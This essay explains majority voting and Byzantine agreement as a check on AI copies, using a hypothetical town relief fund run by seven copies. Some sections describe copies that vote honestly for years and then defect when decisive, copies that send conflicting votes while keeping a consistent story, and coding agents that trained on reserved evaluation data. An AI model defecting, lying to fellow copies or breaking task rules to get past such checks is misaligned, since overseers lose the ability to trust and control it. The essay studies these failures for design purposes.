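# Majority voting and Byzantine fault tolerance among copies of an AI

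## What would copies of an AI vote on, and how can a copy go wrong?

An AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. An operator can therefore run many copies, put the same question to all of them and act on the answer that most of them give. If one copy has gone wrong, the others outvote it. Voting looks like a way to keep an AI's goal from changing over the years, since a goal stored in many copies seems harder to lose than one stored in a single copy. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how advanced AI could make institutions last, lists majority voting among AI systems as one defence against such change.

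The idea comes from computer engineering, where designers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts. In triple modular redundancy (TMR), three identical units run the same computation, and a component called the voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority result. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, so that the other versions can outvote one team's mistake. Byzantine agreement theory covers how units can agree on a value when some of them may misbehave in any way, including by sending conflicting messages to different units. The arc42 engineering reference page *N-Version Redundancy and Voting* explains that a standby machine takes over when a unit crashes, while voting catches a unit that keeps running but returns a wrong answer.

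Engineers developed these methods for processors and programs. An AI copy is a more unusual component, and comparing the goals of two copies is harder than comparing two sums.

### Seven copies of one AI

A language model consists of its weights, often billions of numbers set during training, and a program that uses them to continue a text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the context changes. The context is the instructions, documents and earlier output that the model is working from. Here, a copy means one running instance with its own context, and all copies start from the same stored weights unless stated otherwise.

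Suppose a town sets up a relief fund and has an AI run it. The founders write a short goal telling the AI to pay the money out to residents in hardship, keep the payment logs for twenty-four months, and publish an adequate account of the spending each year. They want this to hold for decades, so the operator starts seven copies from the same weights, gives each the same text, and puts a voter between them and the bank account. The voter releases money only if at least four copies agree.

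The goal is now in both the text and the weights, because what an AI actually pursues also depends on how training shaped it. Forethought leaves open whether future systems will keep their goals cleanly separate from the rest of their thinking. Humans do not seem to, since our values are spread over many habits and intuitions, and new experience can shift them.

### Four things to put to a vote

The easiest things for copies to vote on are their stored files, meaning the weights and the goal text. If seven copies start with identical files, those files should stay identical, so a program can compare them bit by bit and, where one differs, restore the value the other six hold. Storage systems already use error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the hardware find and repair flipped bits. Forethought argues that with digital error correction a goal's specification could survive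 for millions or even billions of years, which seems right for the files themselves.

A running copy can make a mistake even when the file it was loaded from is intact. Error-correcting codes protect memory, as *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out, but they do nothing about an error that arises during arithmetic. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *TrainSDC* that a transient fault in computation may produce a wrong result without leaving any lasting state behind, which makes it harder to detect than a fault in storage.

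The copies can also vote on an answer. If the question is how much money the fund has left, the voter compares seven numbers. It may need to accept small differences, since rounding can make two correct calculations differ slightly. arc42 lists this problem as "inexact agreement". If the answer is a letter to an applicant, two good letters will almost never match word for word, so the voter needs a way to decide whether they mean the same thing.

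A vote on a proposed action has a more direct consequence, because the voter's output is a payment. Actions usually have a fixed form, such as a recipient and an amount, so they are easy to match, but several different actions may be reasonable. If three copies propose 400 dollars, two propose 350 and two refuse, five of the seven would pay something but no proposal has a majority. The usual engineering rule is then to flag an error or fall back to a safe state, which for the fund presumably means holding the payment. The majority result alone also doesn't show how close the vote was. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service AI that gets the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice.

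The hardest question is how the goal applies to a new case. For example, the founders' text does not settle whether a family is in hardship if it owns a valuable house but cannot pay the heating bill, and there is no stored answer to compare with. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) illustrates the distinction with two rules that the relief fund also has. A few lines of code can check whether logs go back twenty-four months, but no amount of code can check whether a disclosure is "adequate".

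Rhodes asked four models to say which conditions a fixed check could settle and which needed a judge. He measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance, so the models did not reliably agree on which of those conditions needed a judge.

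Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied a problem closer to the fund's in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave three models OpenAI's full model spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, and had them judge whether responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and kappa for the three was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from reading the same principles differently. These were different models, so seven copies of one model would probably agree more often. But that extra agreement would come from their common training, so it would be weak evidence that the founders meant what the copies agreed on.

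### Why copies with the same weights differ

The most common reason copies differ is that operators deliberately allow randomness. They usually let the program draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely token. The effect is large when the AI works as an agent, meaning it uses tools over many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repairs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small differences grew into different strategies.

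An operator can remove this randomness by fixing the random number generator's seed, or by setting the temperature to zero so that the program always picks the most likely token. Seven copies with the same weights and context should then write identical text, but in practice they usually don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

The lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as the physicist's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

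The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its routines add numbers depends on the batch size. The same routine returns the same result every time for the same batch, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation.

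Tiny differences of this kind can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "know" got 46.64% and "have" got 46.65%, and the two texts differed from that point on. Across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit format nearly eliminated the variation.

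Thinking Machines Lab removed it another way, with routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out the same. In a separate test on a smaller model, the routines slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. According to *DiFR* (2025), the match holds while the model, software and device all stay fixed, but real deployments often mix them. If the relief fund's operator spreads the seven copies over different sites and kinds of chip to protect them from a local failure, their outputs may no longer match exactly.

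A naive voter that drew seven texts independently from the lab's 1,000 and required four to match exactly would nearly always report a deadlock. There are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven, so a text with share *p* of the total supplies four or more of the seven with probability at most 35*p*⁴. No share is above 0.078, so the chance that any text wins is at most 35 × 0.078³, or about 1.7%. Numerical noise of this kind may not threaten the goal much, since the first split was between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", and both are true. But the voter can't use the simplest test for a faulty copy (one that departs from what it was meant to do), which is to check whether its text differs, because a healthy copy's text can differ too.

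Hardware errors are rarer and can be worse. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits while small language models were running. A single flip disturbed 21.7% of runs on average, mostly by crashing them, and eight flips disturbed 85.6%. Silent data corruption, in which the chip returns a wrong result without warning, is more dangerous than a crash because it is harder to notice. In one run, a single flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. The damage can then spread because the model takes its own output as input. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how one corrupted token can distort everything after it.

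If the copy is still in training, the error can also end up in the weights. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical models on healthy machines and on machines that had failed tests for silent corruption. The healthy machines matched one another exactly, but the weights on the defective ones drifted from the correct values, even though the usual measure of training progress looked much the same.

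Copies can also diverge because their contexts differ. After a year, the fund's seven copies may have handled different applicants and read different letters. Even small changes can alter a judgement. When Rhodes reworded conditions without changing their meaning, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 44% of the borderline ones, compared with 7% of the controls. Larger changes could produce goal drift, a change in what a copy pursues that comes from learning, context or further training. Further training alters the weights, so a bitwise comparison can detect that the files differ, but not whether the copy still has the same goal.

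An intruder might also tamper with one copy by editing its weights or slipping new instructions into its context. If the intruder changes the master file before the operator copies it, all seven files match and the comparison finds nothing. The comparison also misses unintentional flaws that predate the copying. For example, if training left the AI with a habit of reading persistence as a sign of hardship, every copy has that habit.

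### Random, shared and chosen errors

For a vote, the physical cause of an error matters less than how errors are distributed across the copies. A random error, such as a stray bit flip, affects one copy without making the same error more likely in the others. A shared error has one cause that affects several copies together, and engineers call the result a common-mode failure. A chosen error is one a copy makes because it serves the copy's goals. Such a copy can vote correctly for years, then defect when its vote would decide the outcome. An intruder who controls a copy can use it in the same way.

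The causes do not fit neatly into these kinds. Hardware trouble may not be random, because copies on the same kind of chip depend on the same supporting software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a fault in the compiler for one of the three chip types that run Claude affected requests to one model for almost two weeks. Context can also make seven copies drift, perhaps in different directions if each reads a different letter, or in the same direction if they all read the same persuasive one.

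Each copy samples at random, but all the copies sample from the same model. The failures of the agent that Bjarnason and colleagues measured were concentrated on certain tasks. It failed all five tries on 47.1% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 12% expected if every try on every task had the same independent 34.4% chance of success.

It can be even harder to tell a random error from a deliberate one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were all among those ten, so a selector that took the best result would have picked a run that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia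 and Pafka describe what the code did but make no claim about intent, and the same code could have come from a careless mistake or a deliberate shortcut.

### Honest copies and faithful copies

An honest copy follows the voting protocol by reporting the conclusion it actually reached, and reporting the same one to everyone. A faithful copy still holds the original goal. These two properties are easy to confuse, and much of what voting can and cannot do for a goal depends on the difference.

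Suppose all seven copies of the relief fund's AI read a well-argued essay claiming that money does more good in medical research than in household bills, and all are persuaded. At the next vote, each truthfully reports that the fund should pay a laboratory. The copies are being honest, but they are not being faithful to the fund's purpose. The voter still receives seven matching votes, and if the copies have only read the essay and not trained on it, their stored files also match bit for bit.

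Conversely, one copy might keep the original goal, notice that the other six have drifted, and send false votes to block them. That copy is faithful to the original goal but dishonest, and a protocol designed to catch rule-breakers would treat it as the faulty one. The theorems on Byzantine agreement, some of which require more than two thirds of the copies to be honest, use "honest" only to mean following the protocol.

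## How does majority voting remove random errors?

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. He presented the work in lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956, when a computer might contain thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire. His basic method was a majority vote among identical machines. He thought it more realistic that failures would depend on one another, but for his calculations he assumed that each part fails with a fixed probability, independently of the others. This assumption of independence fits random errors but not shared ones.

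### From three copies to seven

Suppose three copies of the relief fund's AI answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant lives in the town, and each is wrong with probability *p*. The majority is wrong if two copies are wrong or if all three are. There are three ways to pick the two wrong copies, and each has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). All three are wrong with probability *p*³. The total is

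3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each copy is wrong one time in 100, the vote is wrong with probability 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about one time in 3,400. When *p* is small, the first term is much larger than the second, so cutting each copy's error rate to a tenth cuts the vote's error rate to about a hundredth.

For any odd number *n* of copies, the probability that the majority is wrong is

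Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*. Some values:

| One copy wrong | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 7 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

If each copy is wrong 40% of the time, the vote barely helps, and at 60% it makes errors more likely. Voting favors whichever answer the copies already tend to give, so when they are wrong more often than not, adding copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win. At exactly 50%, the number of copies makes no difference. Von Neumann pointed out that a part that is wrong more than half the time becomes useful if you reverse its output. That works for a vacuum tube that is wrong in a known way, but the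 fund's operator doesn't know in advance which questions the copies will tend to get wrong.

The relevant *p* is also the error rate on the question being voted on, not the average over all questions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on self-improving coding agents, gives results for 30 AI workers on the same 55 software tasks. The workers differed in capability and in the feedback they received. On 23 of the tasks (42%), at least half of the workers failed, so a simple majority vote would also fail.

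When a question has many possible answers, the formula slightly overestimates how often a wrong answer wins. Two copies that miscalculate a payment may get different amounts, in which case the voter finds no majority and holds the money. So if the copies' errors are independent and the voter works, the probability that three copies release a wrong payment is at most 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

### When the voter fails

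The voter is also a part, and it can fail too. If it reports the wrong result with probability ε, von Neumann's formula for the final error is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

If the copies and the voter are each wrong 1% of the time, the whole system is wrong about 1.03% of the time, so the fund would do slightly better with a single copy and no voter. A program that compares seven payment amounts should fail far less often than an AI does. But if the copies write letters and another AI must judge whether they mean the same thing, the voter could easily be as unreliable as the copies.

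One remedy is to have several voters. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) described this arrangement for computers in space and military systems that nobody could repair during operation. The computer is split into modules, and each module is built three times. Between stages there are three voters, each of which reads all three outputs and feeds one module of the next stage. A broken voter then spoils the input of only one module, and the other two modules outvote it in the next vote.

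This works at every stage except the last because, as von Neumann noted, a machine with a single output can't be more reliable than the part that produces it. The fund could run three voters and ask the bank to pay only when two of them send the same instruction, but the bank's checking program would then be the last voter, and its errors would go uncorrected.

Majority voting removes more errors when the machine is divided into smaller modules, up to a point. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 37% chance of completing its task without a failure. Tripling the whole computer and voting once at the end lowers the chance to 31%, because each copy is more likely to fail than not. Dividing the computer into 60 modules, tripling each, and voting after each one raises it to 95%, if the voters are perfect. With voters that work 99.9% of the time, the best design has about 1,000 modules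 and reaches 98.8%. Beyond that, the extra voters add more failures than they remove. The best design needs about six times the original hardware, while 67 modules reach 95% with 3.2 times.

Von Neumann studied what happens when a signal passes through repeated stages of such voting. If each voter fails at least one time in six, the errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. Below that rate, the error settles slightly above the voter's failure rate. For example, voters that fail 8% of the time give a final error of about 10%. He could prove that the method works for any circuit only if the parts fail less than 0.73% of the time. The number of parts also roughly triples with every step of the calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep needs about 10⁷⁶ parts.

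His second design avoids both the tripling and the limit set by the last part. It carries each signal on a bundle of wires. The signal is "yes" if at least 93% of the wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 10% of the wires are wrong, one round of error-free votes reduces that to 2.8%, and a second reduces it to 0.23%. The shuffling keeps wires that share a recent history out of the same vote.

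In a version built from one kind of logic gate, with each gate failing once in 200 operations, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunctioned in about 3% of operations. Bundles of 10,000 malfunctioned in about 3 of every ten billion. Von Neumann estimated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he conceded was impractical. But adding 25% more wires would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

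### Why faulty copies must be repaired

The calculations so far treat errors as temporary. If a faulty copy stays faulty, voting without repair improves reliability at first but eventually makes the system less reliable than a single copy.

Engineers often assume that a unit fails at a constant rate λ, so the chance it still works after time *t* is *R* = e^(−λ*t*). A system of three units with a perfect voter still works with probability 3*R*² − 2*R*³. This equals *R* when *R* is one half, at *t* = ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. After that, a single unit is more likely to still work than the three-unit system.

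If units last ten years on average, a single unit has a 90.5% chance of still working after one year, and a trio has a 97.5% chance. The chances are equal after 6.9 years, and after ten years the single unit's is higher, at 37% compared with 31%. The trio also has a shorter average life of 8.3 years, because the first failure comes after 10/3 years on average and the second after another 10/2. For founders who want their goal to last for decades, tripling the AI and leaving it alone would be worse than using a single copy.

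Repair makes a sound majority last much longer, because the majority is then lost only if two of the three copies go wrong within the same repair period. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong in any month. Without repair, three copies keep a sound majority for about seven years on average. If the operator replaces every faulty copy at the end of each month, the average is about 280 years.

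Stored information needs the same upkeep. Gács (1986) pointed out that information held anywhere during a computation decays unless something actively maintains it. Von Neumann had already shown how a memory decays if it has probability ε of flipping in each cycle. After *s* cycles, the chance that it holds the right value is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ˢ, which falls towards one half. The same happens to each of three such memories left alone, so a majority vote among them eventually becomes little better than a coin toss.

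A rough calculation supports Forethought's claim that a stored goal could last for billions of years, provided that the storage is regularly repaired. If each bit of memory has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any given day, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without flipping. If each bit is instead stored three times, and all three copies are reset once a day to the value that at least two of them hold, the bit is lost only if two copies flip on the same day. The chance of that is about 7 × 10⁻²² per day, but a petabyte contains 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million of them would still be wrong after a billion years. With five copies of each bit, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

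Keeping copies at separate sites protects against fires and floods. If each of five sites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its data on a given day, and the operator always restores it by the next day, the chance of all five losing their data on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. This assumes that accidents are independent, that the reset program works, and that someone will replace the hardware for a billion years, which seems doubtful.

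Besides resetting a file, an operator can reset a running copy by ending it and starting a new one from the stored weights with a clean context. This removes whatever went wrong in the old context, but also everything useful the copy had learned there.

### Why longer tasks need only a few more copies

An AI that has to make a million correct decisions in a row needs a very low error rate for each one. Adding copies reduces the vote's error rate exponentially, while the chance of a mistake grows only about in proportion to the number of decisions. When each copy is wrong 1% of the time, every extra pair of copies cuts the vote's error rate by a factor of roughly 25 to 30. Nine copies can make a million decisions with about a 99% chance of no mistake, and thirteen can do the same for a billion, so a task a thousand times longer needs only four more copies.

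In general, the number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total work grows only slightly faster than the task itself. The number of copies also depends heavily on *p*, and becomes very large when *p* is near one half.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a language model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models asked to write out the whole solution went wrong after at most a few hundred steps.

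The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for every vote on every move. Each call includes the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position. MAKER keeps calling the model until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-*k*, and then passes the winning position to the next step.

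Suppose there is only one competing wrong answer and each vote is right with probability *p*. For any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence in which right and wrong votes trade places. The two sequences differ by *k* votes, so the first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

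If the model is wrong once in 1,000 times, requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is then about 35%. A lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. Each additional vote of lead is enough for a task about a thousand times longer, so the required lead grows logarithmically with the length of the task.

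Less accurate models need much bigger leads. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, the formula gives a lead of 4 votes if the model is right 99% of the time, 8 if it is right 90% of the time, and 40 if it is right 60% of the time. At 60%, each step takes about 200 votes on average.

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on random samples of steps and estimated what each would cost. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it was accurate enough and much cheaper overall than the other commercial models they tested. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were close to independent. They set *k* to 3 and sampled the first vote on each step at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1.

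MAKER also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, rather than repairing them and counting their votes. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about once in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long response, the model misread the position and then kept contradicting itself until it reached the token limit. Such responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such steps, but there were many more when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

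The full system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. The first three votes on each step took nearly all the computation, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but some responses misread one list and thought disk 14 was at the top of its peg when it was at the bottom, so they moved disk 13 onto it instead. These responses wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted them as two separate answers, which split the wrong vote. The right answer won, and extra samples drawn later put it further ahead. But Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest, and they warned that one such step could ruin a long task.

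### What made it work

MAKER succeeded on a task that suits voting unusually well. Every step was tiny, and the prompt already contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each answer was a short list of numbers that a program could compare exactly. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the main condition for the method is that on every step the model must be more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one.

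MAKER also had repair built in. Each call ended after one move, and the next began with only the position that won the vote, so confusion in one response could not carry over to the next call. The model also had almost no chance to drift from its goal, since no call lasted long enough to gather much context. Checking the relief fund's payment logs could be split into short steps like these. Deciding whether a family with a valuable house is in hardship is harder to split, and there may be no agreed right answer for the votes to favour.

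Even a puzzle with short steps and exact answers can fail to meet the last condition. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) compared the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces on a row have to swap places. They again gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time. On Towers of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. On Checkers Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

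With 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, voting until one answer led by 3 votes raised the success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces a side, which takes 168 moves, the success rate with voting was only 16%. More votes would not have helped, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer on the hard steps. Pushkin and Abbé raised the 12-piece success rate to 56% by having the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, which made it more accurate on the hard steps.

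## Why can it take more than two thirds honest copies to tolerate a lying one?

A majority vote is simple when one voter collects every answer, but that voter can fail, and an intruder who takes it over controls the relief fund's bank account. The operator could instead have the seven copies send their votes to one another and each count them. A faulty copy can then send "accept" to three of the others and "reject" to the other three, so the honest copies will get different totals even when they count correctly.

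Suppose someone proposes editing the goal file so that the fund can pay for medical research as well as household bills. If some honest copies accept the edit and others reject it, the vote leaves the fund with two goals, which is the kind of change it was meant to prevent.

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied this problem for processors that must agree on a clock time or a sensor reading. Until then, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. They must agree whether to attack or retreat, although some may be traitors. The term "Byzantine fault", meaning a fault that can take any form, comes from this story.

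A voting protocol for the copies should give three guarantees. Agreement means all honest copies settle on the same value. Validity means that if all honest copies start with the same value, they settle on it. Without validity, the copies could reach agreement by rejecting every edit, whatever they thought of it. Liveness means the copies eventually decide.

Lamport and colleagues simplified the task by looking at one sender at a time. If all honest copies record the same vote for each of the seven copies, they can apply the same counting rule and get the same result. So each time a copy reports its vote, the honest copies must all record the same vote for it, and if the sender is honest, that must be the vote it sent.

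### Three copies and one liar

Take three copies, A, B and C. A reports its vote on the edited file to B and C, which then compare notes.

Suppose A is honest and sends "accept" to B and C, but C is faulty and tells B that A voted "reject". B still has to record "accept", because A is honest.

Now suppose A is the faulty one. It sends "accept" to B and "reject" to C, and C truthfully tells B that it received "reject". B has received the same messages as before, so it cannot tell the two cases apart and again records "accept".

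But C has heard "reject" from A and "accept" from B, which is also what it would hear if A had honestly voted "reject" and B were lying. C therefore has to record "reject", so the two honest copies, B and C, have recorded different votes for A.

Further questions don't help, because a faulty copy can keep its story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that three copies can't solve the problem even with unlimited rounds of messages. The formal proof matters, since Lamport and colleagues warned that they had seen equally plausible arguments for false results.

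To keep up its lie, the faulty copy has to work out what the honest copies would send in a situation that isn't happening. *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the distributed computing research blog Decentralized Thoughts, makes this explicit by stating the theorem for an adversary that can simulate the other parties. A faulty copy of an AI should be able to do this easily, since it has the same weights as the other copies and can run the same protocol software.

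### The general rule

If *n* is the number of copies and *f* is the number that may be faulty, the copies can guarantee agreement and validity only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

It takes four copies to tolerate one faulty copy, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three. The relief fund's seven copies can therefore tolerate only two liars, even though four honest copies would outvote three liars in a simple majority vote.

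The general rule follows from the three-copy case. Suppose some protocol let six copies tolerate two faulty ones. Three computers could then run that protocol together, each simulating two copies. If one computer were faulty, at most two of the six simulated copies would be faulty, so the protocol would still work and the two honest computers would agree. Three computers would then tolerate one liar, which is impossible. The same argument works for any *n* up to 3*f*, because three computers can divide the copies so that none simulates more than *f* of them.

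AI copies can't avoid this limit by settling for similar answers instead of identical ones, because Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement is just as hard. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, had a method that kept the loyal lieutenants' attack times within ten minutes of each other, and of the commander's time if he was loyal. The commander could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who ended up with 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other what he had decided and do the same, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants could never make opposite decisions, because their times would be at most ten minutes apart. The method would therefore give exact agreement among three generals with one traitor, which is impossible.

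### How four copies tolerate one liar

A fourth copy, D, is enough to solve the problem. The procedure has three steps:

1. A sends its vote to B, C and D.
2. B, C and D each tell the other two what they received from A.
3. B, C and D each take the majority of the three reports they now have. If a message is missing, they count it as "reject".

Suppose A honestly votes "accept" and D is the liar. B has "accept" from both A and C, plus whatever D chose to send, so the majority is "accept". C gets the same result.

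If A is the liar, it might send "accept" to B and C but "reject" to D. The other three are honest and pass on what they received, so each ends up with two reports of "accept" and one of "reject", and all three record "accept". They only need to record the same thing, because A never had one real vote.

The procedure works even though the honest copies may not find out who lied. When B sees two reports of "accept" and one of "reject", it can't tell whether A sent D a different vote or D misreported A's vote.

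Each copy takes a turn as the sender, and the honest copies finish with identical lists of four votes. Each turn takes nine messages, so the full vote takes 36. With seven copies and up to two liars, the copies need a third round to pass on the reports they received in the second. The method of Lamport and colleagues then needs 156 messages for each sender, or 1,092 in all.

Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found methods whose message counts grow much more slowly as the number of faulty copies, *f*, rises. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds if at least two copies are honest.

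### Why seven copies need five matching votes

A quorum is the number of matching votes that a protocol requires before it acts. Four votes are a majority of seven copies, but a quorum of four can fail if two copies are faulty. Suppose the other five split three to two in favor of the edited goal file. The faulty copies tell the three supporters that they accept the edit and the two opponents that they reject it. The supporters then count five votes to accept and the opponents count four to reject, so both sides reach a quorum and the fund ends up with two goal files.

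With seven copies, at most two of them faulty, a quorum of five prevents two conflicting decisions from both being approved. The proof by Pease and colleagues uses the fact that two large groups must overlap. Any two groups of five drawn from the seven copies share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members. At most two of those three are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest copy doesn't vote for both decisions.

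Counting votes gives the same answer. Both sides would need ten votes in total to reach five each. The five honest copies cast one vote each, and the two faulty copies cast at most two each, which makes nine.

A larger quorum protects better against conflicting decisions, but it makes the system easier to block. If two copies refuse to vote, only five votes are available, so a quorum of six would leave the fund unable to decide. In general, a quorum must be no larger than *n* − *f*, so that the honest copies can reach it alone, and larger than (*n* + *f*)/2, so that any two quorums share an honest copy. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

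For seven copies, the options are:

| Matching votes required | Most faulty copies before both versions could pass | Most silent copies before no version can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

Sridhar, Tas and colleagues give separate limits for these two kinds of failure, under several assumptions about the network. The fund's founders may care more about one than the other. If a vote on the goal file fails, the old file presumably stays in force, which is less serious than having two versions in force. The founders might therefore require six or seven votes to edit the goal and only five for an ordinary payment. But then two copies that refused to agree, or one if the quorum is seven, could block a correction that the goal needed.

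Even with a quorum of five, the vote can fail if the honest copies split three to two and the faulty copies stay silent, because neither side has five votes. Full agreement protocols deal with this by running more rounds, in which honest copies may switch from the value they started with to another.

### What signatures change

The argument about three copies depends on C being able to misreport what A said. Digital signatures prevent this. Each copy uses its own secret key to compute a code for every message it sends. The other copies can check the code with a matching public key, but they can't produce it themselves, and any change to the message makes the code invalid.

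If A signs "accept" for B and "reject" for C, B and C can exchange the signed messages. Both then hold two conflicting votes that only A could have signed, so both know that A is faulty and record "reject" by default. If A honestly signs "accept" for both, C can't forge a "reject" from A to show B. With signatures, three copies are enough to tolerate one liar.

If copy A is faulty, it can still exploit a deadline by sending nothing until the last round, then sending B a signed "accept" too late for B to pass it on to C. B would record "accept" and C would record the default.

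Dolev and Strong (1983), in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, give a protocol that avoids this problem. As Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains, a copy accepts a vote in round *k* only if *k* different copies have signed it, starting with the sender. It then adds its own signature and sends the vote to everyone. The protocol runs for *f* + 1 rounds, so a vote that arrives in the last round needs *f* + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest copy that has already sent the vote to all the others. At the end, a copy records the sender's vote if it has accepted exactly one, and the default otherwise.

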